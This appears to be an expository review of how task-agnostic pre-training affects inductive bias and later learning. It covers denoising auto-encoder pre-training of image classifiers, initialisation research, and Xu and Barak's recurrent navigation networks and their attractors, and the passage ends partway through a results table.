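# Does task-agnostic pre-training shape a network's inductive bias and its later reinforcement learning?

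## Pre-training, inductive bias and the comparison with training from scratch

Task-agnostic pre-training trains a neural network on data or experience that carries no rewards or labels from the task it will later face. The network then learns the task itself, often by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to act from rewards rather than correct answers. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which the network starts from random weights and learns everything on the task, from processing raw input to choosing actions. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the random start as standard practice in reinforcement learning, in contrast to computer vision and language processing, where pre-training on broad data had already proved effective. Researchers hope that a pre-trained network will need less experience of the task or learn a better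 solution to it. Whether it does depends on what the network retains from pre-training.

### Weights, starting points and inductive bias

A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, set how strongly each unit influences the units in the next layer. The weights start at random values (random initialisation). Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the same examples, but they can produce different outputs on other inputs.

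The line y = x passes through the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and nothing in the data favours either answer. A learner that chooses the line does so because of its inductive bias, which Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that every training sample is finite, so generalising from it requires some bias, and a smaller sample or a harder problem requires a stronger one.

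A strong bias can also be wrong. If the curve produced the three points, a preference for straight lines gives bad predictions. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says more generally that the advantage of an inductive bias depends on how well it matches the truth. The bias a network gets from pre-training may therefore help it on one later task and hurt it on another.

A network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture, partly from its training algorithm and partly from its starting weights. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, learns to classify images from fewer examples than a network without that constraint. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on starting weights, in which one architecture needed roughly 20,000 examples to learn a new linguistic rule from ordinary weights, but 100 from weights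 chosen by meta-learning. Meta-learning searches for starting weights that let a network learn many related tasks in a few training steps each. They then meta-trained 430 models of four architectures. In one test, a network saw five labelled objects and had to infer the concept that determined the labels, such as "red and small". From random weights, 200 training steps gave 64 to 73 percent accuracy, depending on the architecture and the input format. From meta-learned weights, a single step gave 82 to 86 percent, and the architecture hardly mattered. All four architectures still failed on problems very different from those used in meta-training.

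This is good evidence that starting weights can carry a lot of inductive bias, but not evidence for task-agnostic pre-training. The meta-learner was trained on labels from tasks closely related to the test tasks, and it tuned the size and direction of the learning steps as well as the starting weights.

The effect of a network's starting weights can also disappear, depending on how the network is trained. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers that differed only in the scale of their random starting weights. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, all of them fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. The gap stayed almost the same when training was extended from 300 passes through the data to 5,000.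 Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, cut the gap to 4.3 points. A well-tuned recipe with larger steps and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removed the gap and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

Das and colleagues explain the persistence with a network of two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. Every pair with ab = 1 fits the single example x = 1, y = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b², so a start at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while a start at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Both networks now give identical outputs, but further training would change them differently because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² toward zero, which erases the effect of the starting weights. The experiments varied only the scale of random weights, so they do not show that Adam or weight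 decay would erase learned structure. They do give a reason to ask, in any study of pre-training, how long the later training lasted and how strongly it changed the weights.

### Learning from reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes a loop in which an agent reads the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there under its policy, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) is the same expectation for taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

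Q-learning estimates these numbers for the best possible policy. After a move from state s to state s′ that earned reward r, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where η is the step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with an exit below the third that pays 1. Every other move pays 0, all estimates start at 0, η is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the first episode only the final move changes anything: the estimate for "down" in cell 3 becomes 1. In the second episode the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 and earns nothing, but the best estimate in cell 3 is now 1, so "down" in cell 2 becomes 0 + 1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.9. Cell 1 has to wait for the third episode, when its estimate becomes 0.81.

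When there are too many states for a table, a network computes Q, and gradient descent reduces the square of the bracketed difference. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's weights directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. For many common kinds of policy, these methods provably reach a local optimum, but their gradient estimates are noisy and learning can be slow.

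Many tasks have sparse reward, which Murphy defines as a reward of zero for almost all states and actions. In the corridor, this only delays learning. In a deep network, the same error signal must also train the internal features that distinguish one state from another, and there is hardly any error to learn from while rewards and predicted values are both near zero. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, describe the problem as a very low ratio of bits of feedback to network weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) notes that when reward is rare, a network can take a long time to develop features that recognise the states leading up to it. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) treats the collapse of internal features as a hazard of such environments and proposes extra prediction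 targets as a remedy. By comparison, predicting the next video frame gives an error for every pixel at every step, whether or not there is a reward.

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) tried to measure how much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning lies in learning features. They destroyed the policy and value output layers of agents that had learned Atari video games, kept the layers below, and retrained the whole network. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned, although they still had to explore and optimise as before. Good features evidently save a lot of time. But these features came from reinforcement learning on the same game, so the experiment does not show whether training without reward can produce them.

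### No reward, no labels, no knowledge of the task

Descriptions of pre-training as "unsupervised" conflate three properties. Xie and colleagues use the word for pre-training without task-specific rewards, and they allow the agent to interact with the environment, learn from unlabelled logs, or use data unrelated to the task. They also include agents that receive an intrinsic reward, for instance for reaching states they predict badly, so "no reward" means only no reward from the later task.

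Pre-training without reward can still use labels. In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) pre-trained small navigating networks without reward, but used the agent's correct position, or the identity of the last wall it had met, as a training target. Wang and colleagues used neither rewards nor demonstrations. Their agents learned to recognise which future states belonged to the same trajectory as a given state and action, and with this signal 64-layer networks outperformed four-layer ones by factors of 2 to 50. However, those agents practised reaching commanded goals and were also tested on reaching them.

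| Training objective | Reward from the later task | Labels from outside the data | Overlap with the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report position or last wall (Xu and Barak) | No | Yes | Similar arena |
| Infer the action between game frames (Shelhamer and colleagues) | No | No | Same game |
| Predict the sign of the game's reward (Shelhamer and colleagues) | Yes | No | Same game and same reward |
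| Reach commanded goals (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Same task |
| Fit random labels to images | No | Yes, meaningless ones | None |

Predicting the game's reward needs no human labels, but it is not task-agnostic. Knowledge of the later task is the hardest of the three to exclude, because someone has to choose the training objective. Xu and Barak chose position and landmarks as training targets based on findings about animal brains, and a designer who knows that the later task is navigation will not choose targets at random.

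### Two links in the claim

The claim that pre-training shapes later learning through inductive bias has two parts. The first is that pre-training changes the network's internal structure, meaning its weights and the patterns of activity they produce. The second is that this structure changes what the network later learns from reward, or how fast. Either can be true without the other. Pre-training might build clear structure that the later task never uses or that later training overwrites. A pre-trained network might also learn faster merely because its weights have a convenient size. Shelhamer and colleagues question whether transfer in their own results captures aspects of the environment or is "merely conditioning the weights".

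After pre-training, Xu and Barak fixed all the internal connections and let Q-learning adjust only the readout, the final layer that turns internal activity into action values. Because the internal connections were fixed, any systematic difference in scores between networks with the same task and readout procedure must come from internal differences that existed before the first reward. Xu and Barak looked for differences in the networks' attractors, the states toward which their activity settles.

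Fine-tuning, in which the later task keeps changing the pre-trained weights, is closer to common practice and gives the network more room to adapt. The result is harder to interpret, though, because the pre-trained weights provide both features and a starting point. That starting point can still constrain the outcome. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks trained from pre-trained weights stay in the same basin, a connected low-error region of weight space, and end up close to one another. How far fine-tuning rebuilds the features (rich learning) or only recombines them (lazy learning) varies.

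### Four controls

A convincing test compares the pre-trained network with a randomly initialized network given the same later training, a network trained end to end, a network pre-trained on irrelevant data, and a competing method given the same total training budget.

Networks with random weights can be a strong baseline for judging pre-training. The six untrained networks in Xu and Barak's study differed in the scale of their connections, and with only a trained readout they scored between 0.51 and 0.91 on the basic task. Comparison with a single badly scaled network would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of pre-training, so the scale of the random weights should match that of the pre-trained ones. Raghu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and spread as the pre-trained weights in each layer, and got similar performance to real pre-training. *Targeted transfer learning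 to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) repeated the comparison on a small dataset and found that the real pre-trained weights performed clearly better. Reuse of features may matter more when the later task has little data. In the Atari games, Shelhamer and colleagues found that calibrated random weights had little effect, while scaling the weights to the data helped in some games but cut the final return in Breakout to 39 percent of the baseline. Their self-supervised objectives helped more often, though one that used no reward, identifying an out-of-place frame, cut the final return in Breakout to 37 percent of the baseline.

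The practical alternative to pre-training is training the whole network from scratch, so that is the comparison that shows whether pre-training is worthwhile. Outperforming a network with frozen random weights is not enough, because nobody would normally train only the readout of a random network. The comparison with end-to-end training is cleanest when both networks use the same learning algorithm, but this can be hard to arrange. Xu and Barak fitted their readouts with a fast least-squares method and trained their end-to-end networks by gradient descent, so the difference in speed reflects the algorithm as well as the starting weights.

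Researchers can test whether the content of pre-training matters by pre-training on irrelevant data. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) found that image features from even a distant task beat random filters. That could mean that distant tasks share useful features, or that almost any training improves the weights. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) gives some support to the second reading. Its networks still showed transfer after pre-training on random labels or random pixels, which contain nothing meaningful to learn. When the experimenters kept one type of pre-trained weight and reset the rest to their starting values, the benefit survived if they kept the fully connected or the convolutional weights, but not if they kept the parameters that normalise activity between layers. The benefit also disappeared when they kept only the singular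 values of the weights, which record how strongly a layer stretches its inputs but not in which directions, so something more specific than size was carrying over. The later task was also memorisation, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain in a game or a maze has the same origin.

The value of an improvement depends on which resource is limited. Suppose a network pre-trains on ten million frames and then masters a game in one million, while an end-to-end network needs five million. The pre-trained network used a fifth of the task experience but more than twice the total data. Task experience may matter more for a robot whose trials are slow and expensive, while total data matters more where computing time is the main expense. The measured benefit also depends on the length of the comparison. Shelhamer and colleagues measured data efficiency as the area under the learning curve.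 Their combined pre-training objective, which included reward prediction, improved it 2.7-fold over the first 10 million iterations and 1.3-fold over the full 60 million.

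## Image classifiers pre-trained layer by layer, 2006 to 2014

Researchers first tested these questions thoroughly on image classifiers. Until 2006 they had little success training networks with many layers from random weights. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that gradient descent from random weights often seemed to get stuck in poor solutions. They credited Hinton and colleagues with a new approach, pre-training the network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training it on the labels. The later task in this work is classification, not reinforcement learning, so the effect of the starting weights is easier to isolate from exploration and sparse reward, which play no part.

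### Pre-training one layer at a time

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, ran the largest set of experiments on the method. Most of them used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. One of their two pre-training methods used denoising auto-encoders, small networks that learn to restore a damaged input. It works as follows:

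1. Set a random subset of the pixels in an image x to zero, which gives a damaged image x̃.
2. Compute the activity of the first layer, h = sigmoid(Wx̃ + b). W holds the layer's weights, b holds a constant for each unit, and the sigmoid function squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Reconstruct the image from that activity, x̂ = sigmoid(Wᵀh + c), with the same weights in reverse.
4. Compare x̂ with the undamaged x, and adjust W, b and c by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
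5. After 50 passes through the data, freeze the layer and treat its activity as the input to a second auto-encoder. Do the same for each further layer.
6. Drop the reconstruction step, add an output layer with one unit per digit, and train the whole network on the labels.

Part of each layer's input is missing, so the layer cannot succeed by copying it and has to learn regularities, for example that a gap in the middle of a pen stroke is probably ink. The method is called "greedy" because each layer is trained to do its own reconstruction well, independently of the layers above it. On MNIST, Erhan and colleagues used the same training images for both stages, so any advantage did not come from extra images.

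### Three explanations

Pre-training might help simply because it gives the weights a better size. It might also start the network in a place from which gradient descent can reach a lower training error, which is the optimisation hypothesis. Under the regularisation hypothesis, it steers the network toward solutions that work better on new images, even if they fit the training images no better. (A regulariser is anything that restricts a learner in order to reduce overfitting. Weight decay is a common example.)

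Erhan and colleagues favoured regularisation and gave a formal picture of it. Divide the space of possible weights into basins of attraction R₁, R₂ and so on, such that gradient descent never leaves the basin in which it starts. Let πₖ be the probability that pre-training puts the weights in basin Rₖ, and let vₖ be the volume of that basin. Pre-training then acts as a prior, a probability distribution over weights θ before any labels arrive:

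P(θ) = πₖ / vₖ for every θ in Rₖ

Without pre-training, πₖ is replaced by rₖ, the probability that a random start lands in Rₖ. The corresponding penalty on a set of weights is −log P(θ). Suppose a basin of volume 1 holds the solutions that generalise well, and a random start lands there 1 time in 100 but a pre-trained start 90 times in 100. Pre-training then lowers the penalty on those solutions from 4.6 to 0.1. The penalty is constant within a basin, so it does not push the weights in any direction once training has begun. Erhan and colleagues meant this only as an illustration, since they had no formula for πₖ or vₖ in a real network, though later theorists have derived an explicit change of penalty for simpler networks.

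### Tests on handwritten digits

Earlier comparisons had used one or a handful of random seeds. Erhan and colleagues picked the best settings for each type of network and then trained it from up to 400 seeds. With pre-training, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but results got worse at five. Without pre-training, error rose after two layers and varied much more from seed to seed. Networks with five hidden layers failed to train without it.

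Erhan and colleagues tested whether the size of the weights was enough by drawing new weights independently from a histogram of each layer's pre-trained weights. The new weights had the right sizes but lacked the coordination that pre-training had produced. The table gives the test error on MNIST in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
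|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.77 ± 0.10 |
| Random weights drawn from the pre-trained histograms | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.11 |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

Pre-training reduced error by 0.40 percentage points in both one-layer and two-layer networks, or about 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Matching the sizes of the pre-trained weights made one-layer networks slightly worse and reduced error in two-layer networks by only 0.08 points, which was not significant. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights mattered, at least in shallow networks.

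If pre-training aids optimisation, it should help a network fit the training images better, whereas if it acts as a regulariser, it should make that fit worse but improve results on new images. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the pre-trained versions ended with a higher training loss but had a lower test loss at any given training loss, which supports the regularisation hypothesis. In one-layer networks, however, pre-training lowered the training loss, and Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain this.

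Bengio and colleagues had earlier found evidence that pre-training helps optimisation. When they restricted the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it could not memorise the training images, pre-trained networks reached a lower training error than networks without pre-training. But the team had stopped training early, which is a form of regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pre-trained networks had a higher training error but still had a lower test error.

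Erhan and colleagues also varied layer size from 25 to 800 units and found that pre-training helped large layers but hurt small ones. Pre-training can fill a small layer with features that capture the main ways in which the images vary, such as the slant of the writing, leaving too little capacity for the features that distinguish a 4 from a 9. This harm could occur if pre-training further restricts an already restricted network, but should not if it only aids optimisation.

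They also checked whether pre-trained and ordinary networks learn different functions. Comparing weights directly would not show this, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Instead, they took 50 networks of each kind, joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one vector, and plotted how these vectors moved during training. The two groups started in separate regions and stayed there. The pre-trained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more alike during training, while the others spread apart. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but the learned features also suggest that pre-trained networks stay close to where they started. In a network trained on a larger set of digits, the first layer's features looked almost the same after 7.5 million updates on labelled images as they had after pre-training.

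### An unlimited supply of digits

A regulariser normally matters less as the data grow, because there is less overfitting to prevent. Erhan and colleagues tested whether this holds for pre-training, using InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless stream of new digits by deforming the original ones. Networks without pre-training received 10 million updates on labelled images. Pre-trained networks received 2.5 million unsupervised updates and then 7.5 million labelled ones. The best amount of weight decay was zero, as expected with so much data, but the advantage of pre-training did not shrink, whether the networks had one hidden layer or three.

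This fits poorly with the regularisation account. A one-layer pre-trained network even made fewer errors on the images it had trained on, as the optimisation hypothesis predicts. With an endless stream of images, training error and test error become nearly the same, so a network can hardly improve on one without improving on the other.

Erhan and colleagues kept the idea of a prior over basins but argued that, unlike an ordinary penalty, this prior is not outweighed by enough data. Gradient descent only moves downhill from the network's current weights, so more data will not move the network out of its basin. The weights also grow during training, which makes a sigmoid network more non-linear and, on their account, makes its basin harder to leave. Early examples, including the unlabelled ones used in pre-training, should therefore have a lasting influence.

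To check this, they replaced one block of a million images at a time in the 10 million training images, using ten different draws for each block, and measured how much the trained network's outputs varied. Replacing early images changed the outputs more than replacing later ones, except for the very last images, which have a large effect when the step size stays constant. Pre-training reduced the variation. The result fits their mechanism, but the comparison of error rates on InfiniteMNIST used only one random seed. They conceded that the conflict between the two kinds of effect appeared, "on the surface, unresolved".

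### Better random starts

Other researchers looked for what was wrong with starting from random weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tracked the size of the signals that pass through a network. While its units respond roughly linearly, a layer with n inputs multiplies the variance of the signal by n × Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of its weights. Researchers usually drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes this factor 1/3. Five such layers shrink the variance to 1/243 of its original value, and the error signals shrink in the same way as they travel back. Glorot and Bengio widened the range to ±√6/√(n + m), where m is the number of units in the layer, which makes the factor exactly 1 for layers of equal size.

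The change was tested on networks with five hidden layers of tanh units, which are S-shaped like the sigmoid but centred on zero. It cut test error from 27.15 to 15.60 percent on synthetic images of overlapping shapes, and from 1.76 to 1.64 percent on MNIST. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals at a stable size removes "a good part" of the gap between ordinary and pre-trained networks.

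This weakens the earlier comparison, because Erhan and colleagues had drawn their ordinary starting weights from the same narrow range. Their histogram test covered only networks with one and two hidden layers, where the shrinkage has little chance to build up. Glorot and Bengio also found that in randomly started sigmoid networks, the top hidden layer quickly got stuck near zero output, where almost no gradient passes. With five hidden layers it never recovered, but pre-trained networks avoided the problem. The five-layer digit classifiers therefore probably failed largely because of the choice of units and starting weights.

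Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out the gain in speed for networks whose units only add up their inputs. In the simplest case, a network has two equal weights whose product u must grow from a starting value u₀ to a target s. The time to reach u is

t = (τ / 2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

where τ is the inverse of the step size. If s is 1, getting to 0.99 takes 5.8τ from a start of 0.001, but only 1.2τ from a start of 0.9. Auto-encoder pre-training leaves such products close to 1, so the later task starts well along the curve. This works only if the directions in which the images vary most are also the directions on which the task depends. MNIST roughly meets that condition, and a pre-trained five-layer linear network learned it faster than one with small random weights, even counting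 the time spent on pre-training.

However, random orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of every signal, gave learning times indistinguishable from those of pre-training, so the gain in speed in these networks did not depend on anything learned from the images. The analysis does not cover accuracy on new images. Saxe and colleagues also reviewed experiments on non-linear networks and found that pre-training was no longer necessary for the best results, although it still sped up convergence and, in some cases, improved generalisation.

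### Rectified units and plentiful labels

Rectified units further reduced the advantage of pre-training. A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), so its slope is 1 whenever it is active and it passes gradients back without shrinking them. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio compared rectified and tanh units with and without denoising pre-training in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011). The table shows test error in percent.

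| Image set | Tanh, random start | Tanh, pre-trained | Rectified, random start | Rectified, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.57 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 52.62 | 50.79 | 50.86 | 49.96 |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 36.46 | 35.89 | 32.64 | 32.86 |
| NORB (toys on cluttered backgrounds) | 19.29 | 17.66 | 16.40 | 16.46 |

With rectified units, pre-training still lowered the error a little on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 training images each. It did not help on NISTP and NORB, which are much larger. Glorot and colleagues also hid some of the NORB labels. Pre-training helped the rectified network a great deal when few images had labels, and the benefit shrank to nothing as they restored the rest. Pre-training also helped on restaurant reviews, with 10,000 labelled examples and 300,000 unlabelled ones. The typical error in predicting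 a reviewer's star rating was 0.746 stars with pre-training and at best 0.833 without.

In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of the number of labels more systematically. They pre-trained convolutional networks with rectified units on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then trained them with varying numbers of labels. With 1,000 labelled images, pre-training alone raised accuracy by 4.09 points from 44.3 percent. By themselves, data augmentation (adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images) raised it by 2.67 points and dropout (switching off random units during training) by 0.59. All three together raised it by 15.86 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects, so the newer techniques did not make pre-training redundant when labels were scarce.

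With all 50,000 labels, pre-training lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. That loss is too small and inconsistent to show clear harm, since a similar comparison in the same paper showed a gain of 0.91 points. When the networks also used augmentation and dropout, accuracy was 86.70 percent without pre-training and 86.44 percent with it. On STL-10, an image set with 100 unlabelled training images for every labelled one, pre-training added 3.87 points. The gain fell to 1.69 points when Paine and colleagues also varied the colours of the labelled images, so better augmentation replaced part of the benefit of pre-training even with so many unlabelled images.

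Meanwhile, computer vision relied heavily on pre-training with labels from a different task, usually classifying more than a million ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary for locating objects in the COCO image set, which has about 118,000 training images. They measured detection accuracy by average precision. After 180,000 training steps, a network with random starting weights scored 36.8 and a pre-trained one scored 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the randomly initialized network scored 41.3 and the pre-trained one 41.1. The additional training took roughly as much computation as the pre-training it replaced.

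The two networks also scored about the same with only 10,000 training images, at 25.9 and 26.0. With 1,000 images, the randomly started network fitted the training data just as well but scored about 3.5 on new images, against 9.9 with pre-training. Further tuning raised the randomly started network's score only to 5.4. Both older hypotheses therefore describe part of the result. Pre-training acted as an optimisation aid when data was plentiful, saving time on the later task without improving the final score, and as a regulariser when data was very scarce, improving performance on new images at the same training error.

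Paine and colleagues noted that unsupervised pre-training had fallen out of favour in image recognition by 2014. It later returned with different training objectives. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) calls its success in image recognition "tremendous" and notes that most uses of pre-training combine a lot of unlabelled data with a little labelled data.

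## Navigating recurrent networks pre-trained on position or on landmarks

The image classifiers of 2006 to 2014 needed no memory, because each image contained all the information they used. An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings has to remember where it has been, so it needs a recurrent network, in which the activity of the units at one step feeds into their activity at the next. Xu and Barak pre-trained such networks on position or on the last wall touched. They likened their two-stage training to that of Erhan and colleagues, but they froze the pre-trained connections before teaching the networks to find rewards.

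### The arena and its variants

The arena is a 15-by-15 grid inspired by the Morris water maze, in which a rat searches for a hidden platform. Each trial starts with the agent in a random cell and its network in a random state. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions. It sees only whether each of the eight neighbouring cells is empty, a wall or the reward, so most places in the interior look identical. The reward is in one of two fixed cells, and a context signal indicates which one.

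Six variants change this basic task. Hole adds obstacles in random places, and Bar adds a horizontal or vertical bar in a random place. ScaleX and ScaleY stretch the arena in one direction and Scale stretches it in both, while the rewards keep their relative positions. Implicit context removes the context signal and indicates the reward's location by wall colour.

An agent's score on a task is averaged over trials from every possible starting cell. Each trial compares the agent's time with that of a near-optimal route, which goes to a corner to establish the agent's position and then straight to the reward. A score near 1 means that the agent was almost as fast as this route, and failing to find the reward within 120 steps scores −1. An average near zero can therefore result from a mix of quick successes and complete failures. The printed formula divides the agent's time by the optimal time,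 but the published scores make sense only if the optimal time is divided by the agent's.

### Two stages of training

The network has 512 units. Their activities at time t form a list of numbers, hₜ, which changes at each step according to

hₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/τ) hₜ + (1/τ) tanh( W hₜ + Wᵢ f(zₜ) + Wₐ Aₜ + W_c Cₜ )

Here f(zₜ) is what the agent sees, Aₜ is its last action and Cₜ is the context signal. W holds the connections among the units, and the other matrices hold those from the inputs. Xu and Barak set τ to 2, so half of each unit's activity carries over from the previous step. The readout, Q = W_o h + b_o, computes a value for each of the four moves, and the agent makes the move with the highest value.

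During pre-training the agent did not choose its own moves. It followed a random walk through empty arenas 10 to 20 cells across, while gradient descent adjusted the internal connections to reduce

S = α × (position error) + β × (last-wall error) + γ × (action error)

Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability a temporary readout assigns to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The action error measures how well a readout can identify the last move from two successive states of the network, and Xu and Barak included it as a regulariser. Their main position-trained network, PosNet1, used α = 1 and left out the other two errors. Their main landmark-trained network, MemNet1, used β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. Xu and Barak found these settings by trial and error.

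In the second stage, Q-learning adjusted only the readout. Each action value is a weighted sum of the 512 activities, so finding the best readout for a given set of target values is a linear regression. Xu and Barak solved it with recursive least squares, which updates the solution as new data arrive:

e = W_o H − Y

C ← f C + H Hᵀ

W_o ← W_o − e Hᵀ (C + εI)⁻¹

H holds the activities over 120 steps, and Y holds the target action values. C is a running record of how the units' activities vary together, f gives older data less weight, and the small term εI keeps the inverse stable. Gradient descent would replace the inverse with a single step size, whereas least squares takes larger steps in directions where activity varies little, so it needs far fewer trials.

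### Fixed points and attractors

If the inputs stay constant, the network's current state alone determines its next state through the update equation. A fixed point is a state that the equation leaves unchanged. It is an attractor if the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

A single unit with no input and a connection of strength w to itself is enough to show this. With τ = 2, its activity follows

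h ← ½ h + ½ tanh(wh)

If w is 0.5, the activity shrinks toward zero from any starting value, so the unit loses any information about its past. If w is 2, the unit has two discrete attractors, at about 0.96 and −0.96. From 0.1 the activity rises to 0.15, then 0.22, and settles at 0.96, while from −0.1 it settles at −0.96. The unit can therefore store one of two values indefinitely, even with a small amount of noise, because the activity returns to the nearest attractor.

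Position can take many values, so it needs a different kind of memory. If the unit is linear, tanh(wh) becomes wh, and if w is also exactly 1, the update becomes h ← h, so every value is a fixed point. When an input moves the activity from 0.3 to 0.4, it stays at 0.4, so the unit can add steps to the east and subtract steps to the west. A continuous line of fixed points like this is called a line attractor. A network that tracks both coordinates needs a plane attractor, a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points.

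Continuous attractors are fragile. If w is 0.99 instead of 1, the unit loses half a percent of its activity at each step and 39 percent after 100 steps. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, call this the fine-tuning problem. A trained network has to remember its position only for the length of a trial, so it usually develops approximate fixed points, or slow points, where the activity changes very little from step to step. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the standard way to find them is to search for states h that minimise

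q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

where F(h, x) is the next state under input x. At an exact fixed point, q is zero.

Xu and Barak moved the agent around the arena and labelled each network state with the agent's position and the last wall it had touched. From each of these states they ran the network for m more steps, feeding back the average of the four moves as if the agent were standing still. To test whether the resulting states still encoded position, they used the 15 nearest ones to estimate the agent's position on new walks. For PosNet, the accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, when the activity had drifted to fixed points that no longer encoded position.

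In PosNet1, the slow points formed a smooth surface on which neighbouring points represented neighbouring places in the arena. On closer inspection, this surface consisted of roughly four sheets, one for each wall the agent might have touched last. The network therefore also stored landmarks, although it was not trained to report them. Its estimate of position improved each time the agent touched a wall. In MemNet1, activity settled at four separate points, one for each wall, which did not encode position. The untrained network had no slow points and held only a brief trace of the last wall touched.

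This analysis covered one network of each kind. Xu and Barak also applied a simpler measure to all their networks. They moved the agent through an endless arena with a single wall and calculated how much of the network's activity could be explained by the agent's position and the wall's identity. The position-trained, landmark-trained and random networks fell into clearly separate groups. When they repeated the slow-point analysis with LSTM units, which have built-in memory cells, the results were similar, except that landmark training produced slow regions rather than four distinct points.

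Other findings are consistent with the idea that pre-training of this kind should create attractors. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites evidence that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The finer details of a network's map may depend more on its design. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews networks that learn to track position, some of which develop units like the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. It finds that whether these units develop depends on choices such as the type of unit and whether the network reports plain coordinates.

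### Obstacles and stretched arenas

Xu and Barak scored every network on every task and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in the scores. The first two components accounted for 79 percent of the variance. One reflected task difficulty. The other separated tasks with obstacles from tasks in stretched arenas, and the table gives each task's coefficient on it. The first three columns of scores are for the networks whose slow points they had analysed.

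| Task | Coefficient | PosNet1 | MemNet1 | Random network | Two end-to-end networks | Modular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | −0.49 | 0.73 | −0.94 | −0.15 | 0.70, 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hole | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Basic | −0.21 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89, 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Implicit context | −0.12 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.14, −0.36 | 0.86 |
| ScaleX | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.79 | −0.09, 0.51 | 0.92 |
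| ScaleY | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 0.18, −0.61 | 0.59 |
| Scale | 0.74 | −0.36 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.16, −0.62 | 0.62 |

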